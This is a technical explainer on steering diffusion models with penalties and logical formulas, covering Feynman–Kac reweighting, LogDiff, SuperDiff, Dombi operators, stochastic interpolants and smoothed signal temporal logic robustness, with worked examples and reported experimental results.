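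Alternatives separated by a gap cause a more serious problem. Halfway between the wine formula's two acidity bands, at k = 30, the penalty is about −29.3, which corresponds to a weight of 2 × 10^(−13). A Langevin chain moves in small steps, so it would have to pass through that region to get from one band to the other, and in practice it never does. The correction therefore repairs the distribution within each band but doesn't change how many wines fall in each.

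The earlier diffusion steps set those numbers, and they can be badly wrong. At high noise, every clean estimate lies near the average wine. If one band is slightly closer to that average, the penalty pushes almost entirely toward that band, as it did for the wine with an acidity of 6.9. The exact term also accounts for how likely the wine is to finish in each band. The clean-estimate rule can't reliably reproduce the correct split.

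*Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* attributes part of the difficulty to small guided updates. It describes decoupled annealing, which does not link consecutive noise levels by small steps, so a sample can make larger corrections. This gives the sampler more chances to leave a bad region but does not guarantee correct proportions.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the proportions by running many samples together and giving each a weight that compensates for errors in the guidance. It periodically resamples, copying samples with large weights and dropping those with small ones. In the wine example, it could copy wines headed for the upper band if the guidance had sent too few there. At least one sample has to reach that band, because copying can't produce a kind of wine that no sample represents.

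*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh et al., 2025) obtains the weights by comparing the density a sampler produces with the density it should produce. The paper derives them for combinations of diffusion models, and the same reasoning gives weights for a penalty.

Choose a function r(x, t) that equals c(x) at zero noise and is flat at the highest noise level. At each level, aim for the density q = pₜ(x) e^r(x, t), ignoring its normalising constant. As t falls, the diffusion equation changes pₜ at the rate −½∇²pₜ. The target should therefore change at the rate

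−½ e^r ∇²pₜ − q · ∂r/∂t

Now suppose the sampler adds half the gradient of r to the score and keeps its usual noise. Moving samples with velocity s + ½∇r changes the density at the rate −∇·[q(s + ½∇r)], where ∇· is the divergence. The noise adds ½∇²q, which equals ½∇·[q(s + ∇r)]. The terms with ∇r cancel, and the sum is

−½ ∇·(q s) = −½ e^r ∇²pₜ − ½ q (s · ∇r)

Subtracting this from the required change leaves

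q · (−∂r/∂t + ½ s · ∇r)

The expression in brackets is the rate at which the logarithm of a sample's weight should grow. If r = g(t)c(x), a step of size h adds

h · [−g′(t) c(x) + ½ g(t) s · ∇c(x)]

where g′ is the slope of g. The sampler has already computed the score and the penalty's gradient, so the weights cost almost nothing extra. With exact scores, small steps and enough samples, the weighted population follows the soft target.

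Using the full gradient of r changes the rate to

−∂r/∂t + s · ∇r + ½∇²r + ½‖∇r‖²

This is zero when r is the logarithm of the exact average of e^c, so exact guidance needs no weights. Poor guidance can make the weights very uneven. In the one-dimensional example, suppose r is the clean-estimate penalty, the noise level is 1, and there are two samples at 0 and 1. With the full push, their log-weights grow at rates of about 446 and 249, so a step of 0.01 increases the first sample's weight sevenfold relative to the second. With half the push, the rates are 0 and 5.6, and the weights differ by only 6% after the same step.

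### Results and the loss of diversity

Uneven weights lead to copying, which reduces variety. Copies made early in a run can still develop differently, since each receives fresh noise at every step, but copies made near the end stay almost identical.

Skreta and colleagues observed this when they applied their correction to Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. Even in large batches, all the images came out nearly the same. One remedy they tried was to run 64 samples, keep one image and start again for the next. The other, which they call clipped, was to divide the log-weights by a constant and resample only during part of the run, avoiding the final steps where the weights varied most.

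They tested eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two different colours. On GenEval, an automated check of objects and colours, ordinary guidance scored 0.16, the single-image version 0.27 and the clipped version 0.28. Their human preference scores were 0.87, 0.94 and 1.13, in the same order. But the corrected versions used 64 times as many samples per image, and the comparison did not include the best of 64 samples from ordinary guidance. Dividing the log-weights also makes the method inexact, so the clipped version is better evidence for image quality than for a correct distribution.

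A physical simulation tests correctness more directly. Skreta and colleagues trained a generator on 13 interacting particles at temperature 2 and then sampled at temperature 0.8. The correction reduced the error in the distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048, compared with 0.103 for a model trained directly at the lower temperature. With a sampler that used less noise, however, the correction slightly increased one of the two energy errors, from 6.49 to 7.02.

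Blohm and Garg (2026) extend this approach to logic in *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models*. They point out that the order of adding noise and combining densities generally matters. For example, multiplying two noisy densities gives a different result from multiplying the clean ones and then adding noise, so summing the noisy densities' scores produces biased samples. For their versions of AND, OR and NOT, they derive weights that pass from the parts of a formula to the whole. *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (2025) also proposes an ensemble of samples, aiming to avoid approximate guidance terms altogether.

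The choice of method depends mainly on whether the user needs correct frequencies or a few good samples:

| Goal | Cost per finished sample | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct frequencies, moderately rare condition | 1/Z ordinary runs | Rejection sampling | Cost grows as the condition becomes rarer |
| Correct frequencies, one connected permitted region | One run plus up to thousands of network evaluations | g(t) scaling or clean estimate, then Langevin correction | Needs an accurate score at zero noise |
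| Correct frequencies, separated alternatives | Depends on how many of the parallel runs keep useful weight | Sequential Monte Carlo with Feynman–Kac weights | Near-duplicates; cannot recover alternatives that no sample reached |
| Valid images on a small budget | One run with backward passes | Clean estimate | Too little variety |
| Valid images under a difficult condition | Several times an ordinary run, plus tuning | Universal Guidance or TFG | Biased distribution |
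| One image that scores as high as possible | One full run, forward and backward, per optimisation step | Optimising the starting noise | Slow; searches favour peaks |
| Many samples under one fixed penalty | Training once, then one guided run | Learned guidance, as in Lu and colleagues | New training for each new penalty |

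## Combining conditional diffusion models with AND, OR and NOT

Either a penalty or a diffusion model that has already learned the condition can supply an atom. An image generator trained with labels has one score for "the digit is 3", another for "the digit is blue" and a third for digits in general. Combining these conditions with AND, OR and NOT means combining their scores, and a new formula needs no new training. But each atom must be a condition that some model has learned. That suits "blue" better than "alcohol ≥ 11", because raising the threshold to 11.5 would create a new atom to learn.

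For an atom A, the useful quantity is the difference between two scores:

d_A = ∇ log pₜ(x | A) − ∇ log pₜ(x)

By Bayes' rule, d_A equals ∇ log P_A, where P_A, the posterior of A, is the probability that the finished sample will satisfy A given the current noisy sample x. So d_A, the difference between two network outputs, is the exact guidance term for A. The task is to find the guidance term for a whole formula from those of its atoms.

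### Fixed weights and how OR fails

The older rules use constant weights: d_A + d_B for AND, ½d_A + ½d_B for OR, and −d_A for NOT. The rule for OR is the weakest of the three.

Suppose one model generates wines with acidity normally distributed around 5.5, and another generates wines around 8.5 with the same variance v. Their scores are −(x − 5.5)/v and −(x − 8.5)/v, which average to −(x − 7)/v, the score of a distribution centred on 7. Neither model would produce this blend. Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, saw the same effect in pictures, where "red or yellow" came out orange.

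If both conditions can hold at once, OR instead behaves more like AND. Adding ½d_A + ½d_B to the unconditional score gives the average of the two conditional scores, which some earlier work had used as a rule for AND. Alesiani and colleagues tested this average as a rule for both OR and AND on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten colours. When the formula named one digit and one colour, 26.6% of samples satisfied both conditions and 76.7% satisfied at least one. About 35% of the samples that satisfied the OR therefore also satisfied the AND. A correct OR would have kept this share at about 5%, as in unguided samples.

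### LogDiff

Alesiani and colleagues replaced the constants with weights that depend on the posteriors. Their method, LogDiff, works through a formula from the atoms upward and computes a posterior and a push for each part:

| Formula | Posterior | Push |
|---|---|---|
| NOT A | 1 − P_A | −d_A · P_A/(1 − P_A) |
| A AND B | P_A P_B | d_A + d_B |
| A OR B, if exclusive | P_A + P_B | (P_A d_A + P_B d_B)/(P_A + P_B) |
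| A OR B, if independent | P_A + P_B − P_A P_B | (P_A(1 − P_B) d_A + P_B(1 − P_A) d_B)/(P_A + P_B − P_A P_B) |

Each push is the gradient of the log posterior beside it. For NOT, the gradient of ln(1 − P_A) is −∇P_A/(1 − P_A), and ∇P_A equals P_A d_A. The posteriors combine by the same formulas as in product logic, but unlike a penalty evaluated at a single point, they already average over the possible finished samples.

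Suppose A has posterior 0.9 and B has posterior 0.1. If A and B exclude each other, their weights in the OR are 0.9 and 0.1, so the sampler mostly follows the condition the sample is already approaching. If they are independent, the posterior of the OR is 0.91 and the weights are 0.81/0.91 ≈ 0.89 and 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.01. Under independence, the weights need not add up to one. When both posteriors are 0.9, each weight is only about 0.09, because the sample will almost certainly satisfy the formula without further guidance.

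For NOT, the multiplier is −0.11 at a posterior of 0.1, −1 at 0.5, −9 at 0.9 and −99 at 0.99. The fixed rule always uses −1, so it keeps pushing samples that are already unlikely to have the property and pushes too weakly on samples that are likely to have it.

LogDiff needs an estimate of every atom's posterior at every noise level. A classifier trained on noisy samples can supply it. The sampler uses only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradient, which avoids one source of the invisible pixel changes that can mislead gradient-based guidance. Alternatively, the diffusion model can act as its own classifier. The sampler adds noise to the sample, the model predicts that noise under each condition, and conditions with smaller prediction errors get higher probabilities. This avoids training a classifier but takes extra network evaluations.

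### When the rules are exact

Alesiani and colleagues prove that the rules give the exact guidance term if every AND joins parts that are independent given the noisy sample, and every OR joins parts that are either independent in this sense or mutually exclusive. The posteriors and atomic scores must also be correct.

The AND rule double counts when A and B always occur together. If each has posterior 0.5, then "A AND B" also has posterior 0.5, and its correct push is d_A. The rule instead gives a posterior of 0.25 and a push of 2d_A. A repeated clause in a penalty causes the same double counting.

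A and B must be independent given the noisy sample at every noise level. At the highest level, the sample carries almost no information, so A and B must be independent in the training data. Digit and colour can meet this condition if the dataset pairs them at random, but sweetness and alcohol content in wine probably cannot. Mutual exclusion is easier to establish, because if no finished sample can satisfy both A and B, their joint posterior is zero at every noise level.

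Rewriting a formula can make it meet the conditions. When several independent attributes each take one of a fixed list of values, any formula about them can be written as an OR of the permitted combinations, which are mutually exclusive and are each an AND of independent parts. The digit-sum task is an OR of nine such combinations, such as "3 and 7", and the two digits are independent given the noisy images if the generator produces the images independently. With a digit-conditioned generator and accurate posteriors, LogDiff would keep all nine pairs in their correct proportions.

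The list can become long. Two attributes with ten values each have 100 combinations, but twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million. The number of network evaluations still depends only on the number of distinct atoms, since the rest is arithmetic on the network's outputs. Alesiani and colleagues also prove that any formula about a taxonomy, in which categories are either nested or mutually exclusive, can be rewritten exactly. One such formula is "a mammal but not a dog".

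### Results for images

The main tests used coloured MNIST and Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects that vary in shape, size, orientation and colour. Alesiani and colleagues drew 100 random formulas of each type, generated 100 images for each formula and checked the images with a separate classifier. The table gives satisfaction rates as percentages.

| Formula | MNIST, unguided | MNIST, fixed weights | MNIST, LogDiff | Shapes3D, unguided | Shapes3D, fixed weights | Shapes3D, LogDiff |
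|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 1.3 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| NOT | 90.0 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 98.7 | 96.4 |
| OR, exclusive | 19.2 | 77.0 | 98.0 | 21.9 | 63.3 | 94.3 |
| OR, independent | 19.1 | 76.7 | 97.2 | 23.4 | 74.4 | 96.0 |
| Five ANDs and ORs | 48.9 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 33.2 | 57.9 | 87.6 |

The two methods give identical results for AND because they use the same rule. About one sample in five still fails, probably because of errors in the learned scores and the sampler. LogDiff's large gains are for OR and formulas that contain it. Fixed weights do better on NOT by this measure, but they reduce variety because their constant push away from forbidden images also drives samples away from permitted images that resemble them. When Alesiani and colleagues raised the guidance strength from 1 to 2.5, fixed weights produced fewer combinations of attributes, while LogDiff kept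 most of its variety.

On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the image features of generated and real pictures. Lower values are better. For NOT, LogDiff reduced the FID from 32.9 to 23.6 and raised the satisfaction rate from 75% to 80%. For OR, satisfaction rose from 93% to 97%, but the FID worsened slightly, from 17.1 to 18.5. Both methods satisfied AND in only 63% of images. The conditions were blond hair and gender, which are unlikely to be independent in celebrity photographs, so the AND rule may be inexact here.

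### Repulsive guidance

The NOT rule can also improve images of a single class. Generators often confuse similar classes, so Alesiani and colleagues replaced a request for class A with "A AND NOT B", where B is the class other than A that a classifier rates most probable at each step. The sampler subtracts a multiple of d_B proportional to P_B/(1 − P_B), so the repulsion is strong when the image is drifting toward B and nearly disappears when B is unlikely.

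Applying this to every atom raised the satisfaction rate for AND from 80.4% to 83.6% on coloured MNIST and from 82.4% to 86.4% on Shapes3D. The rate for exclusive OR hardly changed, falling 0.1 points on MNIST and rising 1.3 points on Shapes3D. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, moderate repulsion improved the FID.

### Limits of LogDiff

Alesiani and colleagues name three limits of the method: the independence and exclusion conditions may hold only approximately, it depends on accurate posteriors, and it needs more computation as the number of atoms grows. NOT is the most sensitive to errors in the posteriors. If the true posterior is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.98, the multiplier is −49 instead of −99. In their experiments, they capped the size of these multipliers at 3, which NOT reaches at a posterior of 0.75. Above that level the sampler no longer follows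 the exact rule, so the good results come from a stabilised version of the method.

Another limit comes from Bayes' rule, because conditioning can only select from what the unconditional model generates. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, trained models on scenes with exactly one object and then used the AND rule to ask for objects at several locations. This typically failed, and some images contained no object. No training image had two objects, so "an object here AND an object there" has probability zero under the model.

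Bradley and colleagues obtained several objects by subtracting the score of an empty background instead of the unconditional score. Each difference d then changes only the pixels near one location, so the objects can be added without interfering with each other. Quality fell as the number of objects grew. The goal in this version is an image that matches each model in the region that model controls, even if the whole image is unlike anything in the models' training data, so the method no longer conditions a single distribution on a formula. The choice of attributes also mattered. Yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red or green ones. They attribute this to yellow differing from the grey background mainly in the blue colour channel, which lets it combine easily with colours that don't change that channel.

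### Combining separate models by density

Separately trained models may have no common unconditional score and no classifier that covers all their conditions. Their densities can still provide weights if the sampler can track those densities.

SuperDiff is a 2025 method whose first author, Marta Skreta, also led the work on Feynman–Kac correctors. It updates each model's log-density along the path of the sample. For the sampler used here, a step of size h that moves the sample by Δx changes the log-density of a model with score s by

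s · Δx − ½ h ‖s‖²

The step adds noise, so the change also includes a second-derivative term. The density changes as the noise level falls, and that change contains the same term with the opposite sign. The two terms cancel, leaving only quantities the sampler has already computed.

For OR, SuperDiff weights each model's score by that model's share of the total density. With equal starting weights, the weighted sum is the score of an equal mixture of the models. On coloured MNIST, 96.8% of SuperDiff's samples satisfied exclusive ORs, close to LogDiff's 98.0%. But the two methods target different distributions. If 80% of permitted wines belong in the lower acidity band and 20% in the upper, LogDiff preserves that ratio, while an equal mixture gives 50% to each. Coloured MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit and colour, so the test could not show this difference.

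For AND, SuperDiff chooses weights that add up to one and change every model's log-density by the same amount, so its samples end up equally likely under each model. In the comparison by Alesiani and colleagues, only 26.2% of its samples satisfied both conditions. However, they applied it to different conditions of one model, and it was designed for separate models. Equal density also doesn't guarantee high density, since a sample can be equally unlikely under both models.

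### Dombi operators

Blohm and Garg derived another set of rules from a family of fuzzy-logic operators named after József Dombi. For two densities p₁ and p₂ and a reference density r, such as that of an unconditional model, the operators are:

- AND: (p₁^(−λ) + p₂^(−λ))^(−1/λ)
- OR: (p₁^λ + p₂^λ)^(1/λ)
- NOT p: r²/p

The score for AND or OR is a weighted average of the two models' scores, with weights proportional to p^(−λ) for AND and p^λ for OR (this λ is unrelated to the multiplier on a penalty). AND therefore gives more weight to the model under which the sample is less likely. If p₁ is twice p₂, the second model gets about 52% of the weight under AND at λ = 0.1, 67% at λ = 1 and 99.9% at λ = 10.

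As λ approaches zero, AND and OR both become the plain average of the scores. At λ = 1, OR is the ordinary mixture and AND is half the harmonic mean. As λ approaches infinity, OR becomes the maximum and AND becomes the minimum.

With a weighted average, joining a model to itself by AND also leaves its score unchanged, which solves the simplest case of the repetition problem. The product rule would square the model's density and narrow the distribution.

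The choice of λ is a trade-off between logical accuracy and stable mixing. Formulas that are equivalent under the distributive law can differ in density by a factor of up to 2^(2/λ), which is 4 at λ = 1 and about 1.15 at λ = 10. But a large λ makes the weights change sharply as the sample moves. Blohm and Garg prove an upper bound on the variance of the weight's random change per step. The bound is proportional to λ² times the squared distance between the two scores, so doubling λ quadruples it.

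The choice of λ also depends on the scale of the densities. Log-densities of images can differ so much that even a small λ can put nearly all the weight on one model. For coloured digits, Blohm and Garg used values of 0.005 and 0.05 and combined three models using formulas such as "from model 1 or model 2 but not both". With few exceptions, the samples showed the right digits.

NOT also needs care, because excluding a narrow concept can fail to produce a valid distribution. Its score is 2∇ log r − ∇ log p, which is the older rule with weight −1, so its density is proportional to r²/p. Suppose r is a standard normal density and p is a normal density with variance v. Far from the centre, r²/p behaves like exp(−x² + x²/(2v)), which grows without limit if v is below one half and so cannot be normalised. The Dombi AND limits this problem because its result never exceeds the smaller of its inputs.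 If "NOT p" appears in an AND with an ordinary model, the combined density never exceeds that model's density.

### A test with many clauses

Blohm and Garg tested larger formulas on a problem where every score is known exactly. For k yes-or-no variables, they placed 2^k clusters in k-dimensional space, one for each assignment of true and false. Model i covers the half of the clusters where variable i is true. A correct sampler should produce samples only in clusters that satisfy the formula, and equally often in each. They compared the Dombi operators against products for AND and mixtures for OR, using 16,384 samples and 100 denoising steps.

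| Formula | Dombi, 2 / 5 / 10 models | Products and mixtures, 2 / 5 / 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| XOR (an odd number are true) | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| One-Hot (exactly one is true) | 0.97 / 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

Each entry is the share of samples that landed in a permitted cluster. XOR over ten models has 512 clauses, yet the Dombi operators succeeded 89% of the time and visited the permitted clusters almost equally often. One-Hot over ten models has only 46 clauses, but 45 of them have the form "not both i and j" and contain only negated atoms. For One-Hot, 7% of samples reached a permitted cluster, and the other 93% ended outside every cluster. So the operators rarely selected a wrong assignment, but usually failed to produce a valid sample. Since the scores were exact, better-trained networks would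 not fix this.

### Stable Diffusion and drug design

Blohm and Garg used Stable Diffusion to combine twenty pairs of prompts, such as a mountain landscape and the silhouette of a dog. They scored each image by the lower of its CLIP scores for the two prompts. The average was 25.5 for Dombi at λ = 10, 24.9 for SuperDiff and 24.4 for averaged scores. Dombi's gain over SuperDiff was 0.64 with a standard deviation of 2.56, so it is small compared with the variation between images. SuperDiff's weights fluctuated strongly, especially early in a run. For prompts that excluded a concept, Dombi and standard negative guidance performed about equally well.

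They also generated small molecules intended to bind to two proteins at once, testing 14 protein pairs and five molecule sizes. A docking program estimated how strongly each molecule binds to each protein, and the product of the two scores was the main measure (higher is better). A generator designed for a single protein scored 62.2. The Dombi AND at λ = 1 scored 68.6, and 72.8 with Feynman–Kac correction, which reweights parallel samples. When they squared the models' densities to sharpen the distributions, the scores were 71.4 without correction and 81.6 with it.

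The standard deviations were between 22 and 30. Blohm and Garg also varied λ in an extended table and judged none of the differences there significant. The corrected version still did better in every comparison at each λ, so the correction may help, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

LogDiff's docking results raise a more basic doubt about whether the choice of formula affects binding. Alesiani and colleagues tested one protein pair with four formulas: bind to both, to at least one, to the first but not the second, and to exactly one. More negative docking scores mean stronger binding. Without Feynman–Kac correction, every formula gave average scores of about −9.0 for the first protein and between −8.1 and −8.2 for the second. Molecules meant to avoid the second protein thus bound to it about as strongly as molecules meant to bind to both. With correction, the second protein's score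 was −8.4 for "both" and −7.9 for "first but not second", a difference in the right direction but within the reported variation. The correction also reduced the share of valid and unique molecules under "both" from 98% to 77%.

### Velocities and paths that do not start from noise

Some generative models start from real data, for example to turn a photograph of a woman into one of a man, or one molecule into another. Stochastic interpolants are a framework for such models. They connect a starting sample x₀ to a finished sample x₁ through a path with some noise in the middle, and learn a velocity, which is the average direction of travel at each point and time. They can also learn a score.

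*Logical Guidance of Stochastic Interpolants* (Gerhartz, Alesiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that LogDiff's rules also work for velocities if the path starts from Gaussian noise. The velocity then equals a(t)x + b(t)s, where s is the score and neither a nor b depends on the condition, so any rule that is exact for scores carries over to velocities.

With other starting distributions, the velocity contains an additional average over the possible starting and finished samples. The rules for NOT and exclusive OR remain exact, but the rules for AND and for the OR of independent conditions fail. Two yes-or-no conditions divide the finished samples into four groups. "A AND B" requires the average velocity of one group, but the known velocities for A, for B and for all samples give only three equations for the four group averages. Scores don't have this problem because the logarithm of a product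 of posteriors is a sum.

Gerhartz and colleagues derived the exact error for an AND of independent conditions:

combined velocity − true velocity = −(1 − P_A)(1 − P_B) Δ

Δ = v(A, B) − v(A, not B) − v(not A, B) + v(not A, not B)

The v terms are the average velocities of the four groups. The error is zero if the effects of A and B on the velocity are additive, and it shrinks as either condition becomes certain.

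In the counterexample, samples move along a line to clusters at 0, 1, 2 and 10 with equal probability. A allows the clusters at 0 and 1, B allows those at 0 and 2, and both together allow only 0. The starting points are spread evenly over such a wide range that a sample at position 5 halfway through is equally likely to be heading for any allowed cluster. Its velocity is twice the signed distance to its average destination, which is −9 under A, −8 under B and −3.5 with no condition. The rule gives −9 − 8 + 3.5 = −13.5, but the correct velocity is −10. The formula gives the same error, −0.5 × 0.5 × 14 = −3.5, with Δ = 14. If the sample continued at −13.5, it would finish at −1.75 instead of 0.

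### Alternating transport and correction

The proposed sampler, LoGSI, uses the combined velocity for approximate movement and the combined score for correction:

1. Move the sample one time step along the combined velocity.
2. Hold the time fixed and take K Langevin steps along the combined score.
3. Continue with the next time step.

With exact scores, enough small Langevin steps reach the right conditional distribution at that time, even if the movement introduced an error. Gerhartz and colleagues compared LoGSI with uncorrected samplers that used the same total number of network evaluations. Correction raised the satisfaction rate by up to 14 percentage points when turning letters into coloured digits under an AND constraint, and by up to 18 points when turning photographs of women into photographs of men with conditions on hats and glasses. The FID improved in both tasks.

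For molecules with conditions on rings and oxygen, the share that was both chemically valid and correct rose by up to 16 points, but the share that was valid fell. Gerhartz and colleagues attribute this drop to too few correction steps, since the exact target contains only valid molecules.

Other results also suggest that the correction was far from complete. With five correction steps per time step, 90.4% of the digit images satisfied an AND when the movement used the combined velocity, 65.0% when it used the average of the two conditional velocities, and 15.0% when it used the unconditional velocity. If the correction had converged, the choice of velocity would not have mattered.

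In editing tasks, enough Langevin steps would erase the original face or molecule, because the distribution they approach at a fixed time doesn't depend on the starting sample. Edited results moved further from their sources as K increased, though they stayed closer to them than random pairs are to each other. With larger Langevin steps, edited molecules satisfied their formulas more often but lost most of their resemblance to the originals.

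SuperDiff's AND does not transfer directly to this setting. It keeps the gap between the models' log-densities constant, which works when every model starts from the same noise, so the gap starts at zero. A real photograph can have different densities under the two conditions at the start, and that gap then remains to the end.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides the models' scores | Extra work per step | When it reaches its target |
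|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Nothing | Almost none | AND of independent conditions |
| LogDiff | A posterior for every atom, usually from a noise-aware classifier | One classifier evaluation | Parts independent or exclusive given the noisy sample |
| SuperDiff | Running log-densities | A little arithmetic | OR as an equal mixture; AND as equal density |
| Dombi | Running log-densities, and a reference model for NOT | A little arithmetic; parallel samples if corrected | With Feynman–Kac weights, many samples and a valid target density |
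| LoGSI | Velocities and, for OR and NOT, posteriors | K more evaluations of every score the formula uses | With enough correction steps, under LogDiff's conditions |

LogDiff is the natural choice for combining several labels of one conditional model, because it targets the model's own conditional distribution and its assumptions can be checked against labelled data. It has no advantage over fixed weights when a formula contains only AND. Dombi operators are better suited to separately trained models, particularly when a formula repeats or excludes conditions, but a trial run is advisable before using them with long lists of exclusions.

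A formula can also mix learned conditions with penalties. For "the digit is 3 AND the upper half is brighter", the sampler can add d_A for the digit to the penalty's guidance term if the two conditions are independent given the noisy sample. An OR between them is harder because its weights require the posterior of the brightness condition, which the clean estimate approximates poorly when the penalty is steep.

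## Enforcing rules over time in generated trajectories

Some generators produce trajectories, such as the path of a car or the movements of a robot arm. Rules about trajectories often concern order and deadlines. The epidemic rule "at most 20 infected at every time step" needed only a chain of ANDs, but "come to a stop before entering the junction" depends on which event happens first. Writing out such a rule for every time step produces a very long formula. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, expresses these patterns concisely. It also gives every trajectory a signed score, called robustness, whose gradient can steer a generator.

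### Always, eventually and until

The atoms of signal temporal logic are inequalities about one moment. Three operators extend them over a window of time:

- "Always A" means that A holds at every moment in the window.
- "Eventually B" means that B holds at one or more moments in the window.
- "A until B" means that B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds at every moment up to and including that one.

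Suppose a robot arm picks up a part and hands it to a person. The gripper must pick up the part between seconds 3 and 5 and stay out of the area where the person reaches until it has done so. It may then enter the area for the handover. The table shows a trajectory with one sample per second. The first margin is the gripper's distance from the area, which is negative when the gripper is inside it. The second is 0.2 m minus the gripper's distance to the pick-up point, so it is positive when the gripper is close enough to pick up the part.

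| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for "clear of the area" (m) | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Margin for "at the pick-up point" (m) | −1.8 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.7 |

Robustness is the minimum for AND and "always" and the maximum for OR and "eventually", while NOT reverses the sign. "Always clear" has robustness −0.3, the lowest value in the first row. "Eventually at the pick-up point", for seconds 3 to 5, has robustness 0.15.

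"Clear until at the pick-up point" combines the two operations. For each possible pick-up time, take the smaller of the pick-up margin at that time and the lowest "clear" margin so far:

- Second 3: min(−0.2, −0.1) = −0.2
- Second 4: min(0.1, −0.1) = −0.1
- Second 5: min(0.15, −0.1) = −0.1

The maximum of these is −0.1, so the trajectory violates the rule by 10 cm. If the gripper had passed 5 cm outside the area at second 2, the result would be +0.05 and the trajectory would satisfy the rule. It would still violate "always clear" because of the handover at second 6.

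The size of the robustness indicates how much the margins can change without affecting whether the trajectory satisfies the rule. Here, the result stays the same if every margin changes by less than 0.1. Taking a minimum compares the margins directly, so their units matter, as they did for wine, and a rule that mixes metres with metres per second needs a common scale.

The log-probabilistic translation could also handle "always" by adding one penalty for each time step, but the total would then depend on the sampling rate. The penalty for a one-second violation would be about ten times as large at 50 samples per second as at 5, although neighbouring samples carry almost the same information. Taking the minimum over time steps avoids this double counting.

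We can use a robustness value ρ as the margin in the earlier formula for an inequality, which gives the penalty −ln(1 + e^(−kρ)) with hardness k. Many trajectory generators instead use ρ as the reward. That reward keeps rising after the trajectory satisfies the rule, so under a speed limit, it favours cars that drive well below the limit.

### Smoothing the minima and maxima

Robustness has the same weakness as Gödel logic, which also uses minimum and maximum. In the example, the value −0.1 comes entirely from second 2, so only that sample gets a gradient. When another sample becomes the worst one, the gradient jumps to it. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) describes exact solvers that avoid gradients. Such a solver adds an integer variable for every atom at every time step, and its running time grows exponentially with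 the number of these variables.

The usual smooth replacement for the maximum of m values is log-sum-exp:

(1/β) · ln( e^(βv₁) + … + e^(βvₘ) )

Negating the inputs and output of the smooth maximum gives a smooth minimum. In both, β controls how closely the result follows the exact value. The smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by up to ln(m)/β, reached when all m values are equal. logLTN rejects the smooth maximum because of this excess, which is 0.46 for 100 equal values at β = 10.

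That overestimate is enough to make a violation look like success. Suppose the arm's sensors record 50 samples per second and the gripper waits at the pick-up point for two seconds. About 100 possible pick-up times then score −0.1, because the same earlier violation limits all of them. With exact inner minima, log-sum-exp gives −0.1 + 0.46 = +0.36, which looks like a comfortable safety margin. Limiting the excess to 0.05 would require β ≈ 92, and the gradient would again change abruptly.

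*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth measure sound if a positive value guarantees that the exact robustness is positive, and reverse-sound if a negative value guarantees that the exact robustness is negative. A measure built from log-sum-exp has neither property for any finite β, although it approaches both as β grows.

Gilpin and colleagues obtain soundness by replacing the smooth maximum with a weighted average that favors larger values, since an average can't exceed the largest value. For the three pick-up margins −0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, the exact maximum is 0.15. At a parameter of 10, log-sum-exp gives 0.199 and the weighted average gives 0.125. They keep log-sum-exp for the minimum, which it never overestimates. The guarantee also requires negation normal form, in which negation applies only to individual predicates, because negating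 a larger subformula would turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

Smoothing can also make long signals slower to evaluate. *ScanSTL* (2026) speeds up an exact "until" by splitting the signal into blocks and combining the results in any grouping. The result of the smoothed version depends on the grouping, so it can't use this method.

### How long horizons dilute the gradient

A simpler way to make log-sum-exp sound is to subtract its largest possible excess, ln(m)/β. This doesn't change the gradient, so every sample still gets a share. Over a long trajectory, thousands of harmless samples can together receive more of the gradient than the few that violate the rule.

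Suppose 10 samples violate an "always" rule equally, and N others have margins that are higher by Δ. Log-sum-exp gives the violating samples the share

10/(10 + N e^(−βΔ))

Keeping the worst-case error at a fixed ε requires β = ln(m)/ε, where m = N + 10. If Δ is half of ε, the violating samples get 34% of the gradient when N is 400, 14% when N is 4,000 and 5% when N is 40,000. The gradient that corrects a robot's mistake therefore gets weaker the longer the robot waits afterward.

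*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, October 2026) sets two requirements for a smooth approximation of robustness. First, it must never exceed the exact value, and its maximum error must be known before optimisation starts. Second, when a fixed gap separates violating samples from the others, the violating samples' share of the gradient must stay above a positive limit, however long the trajectory becomes.

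Their construction assigns each value vᵢ a weight pᵢ. The weights can't be negative, must add up to one and maximise

∑ᵢ pᵢvᵢ − (γ/2) ∑ᵢ pᵢ²

The first term alone would put all the weight on the largest value. The second discourages concentration, so values close to the maximum share the weight. The solution is

pᵢ = max(vᵢ − θ, 0)/γ

where the threshold θ makes the weights add up to one. Values at or below θ get a weight of exactly zero. This mapping from values to weights is called sparsemax, and the weights are also the gradient. For a minimum, the signs of the inputs and the result change as before. A constant shift then keeps the result at or below the exact value: adding γ/(2m) to the maximum, or subtracting γ/2 from the minimum.

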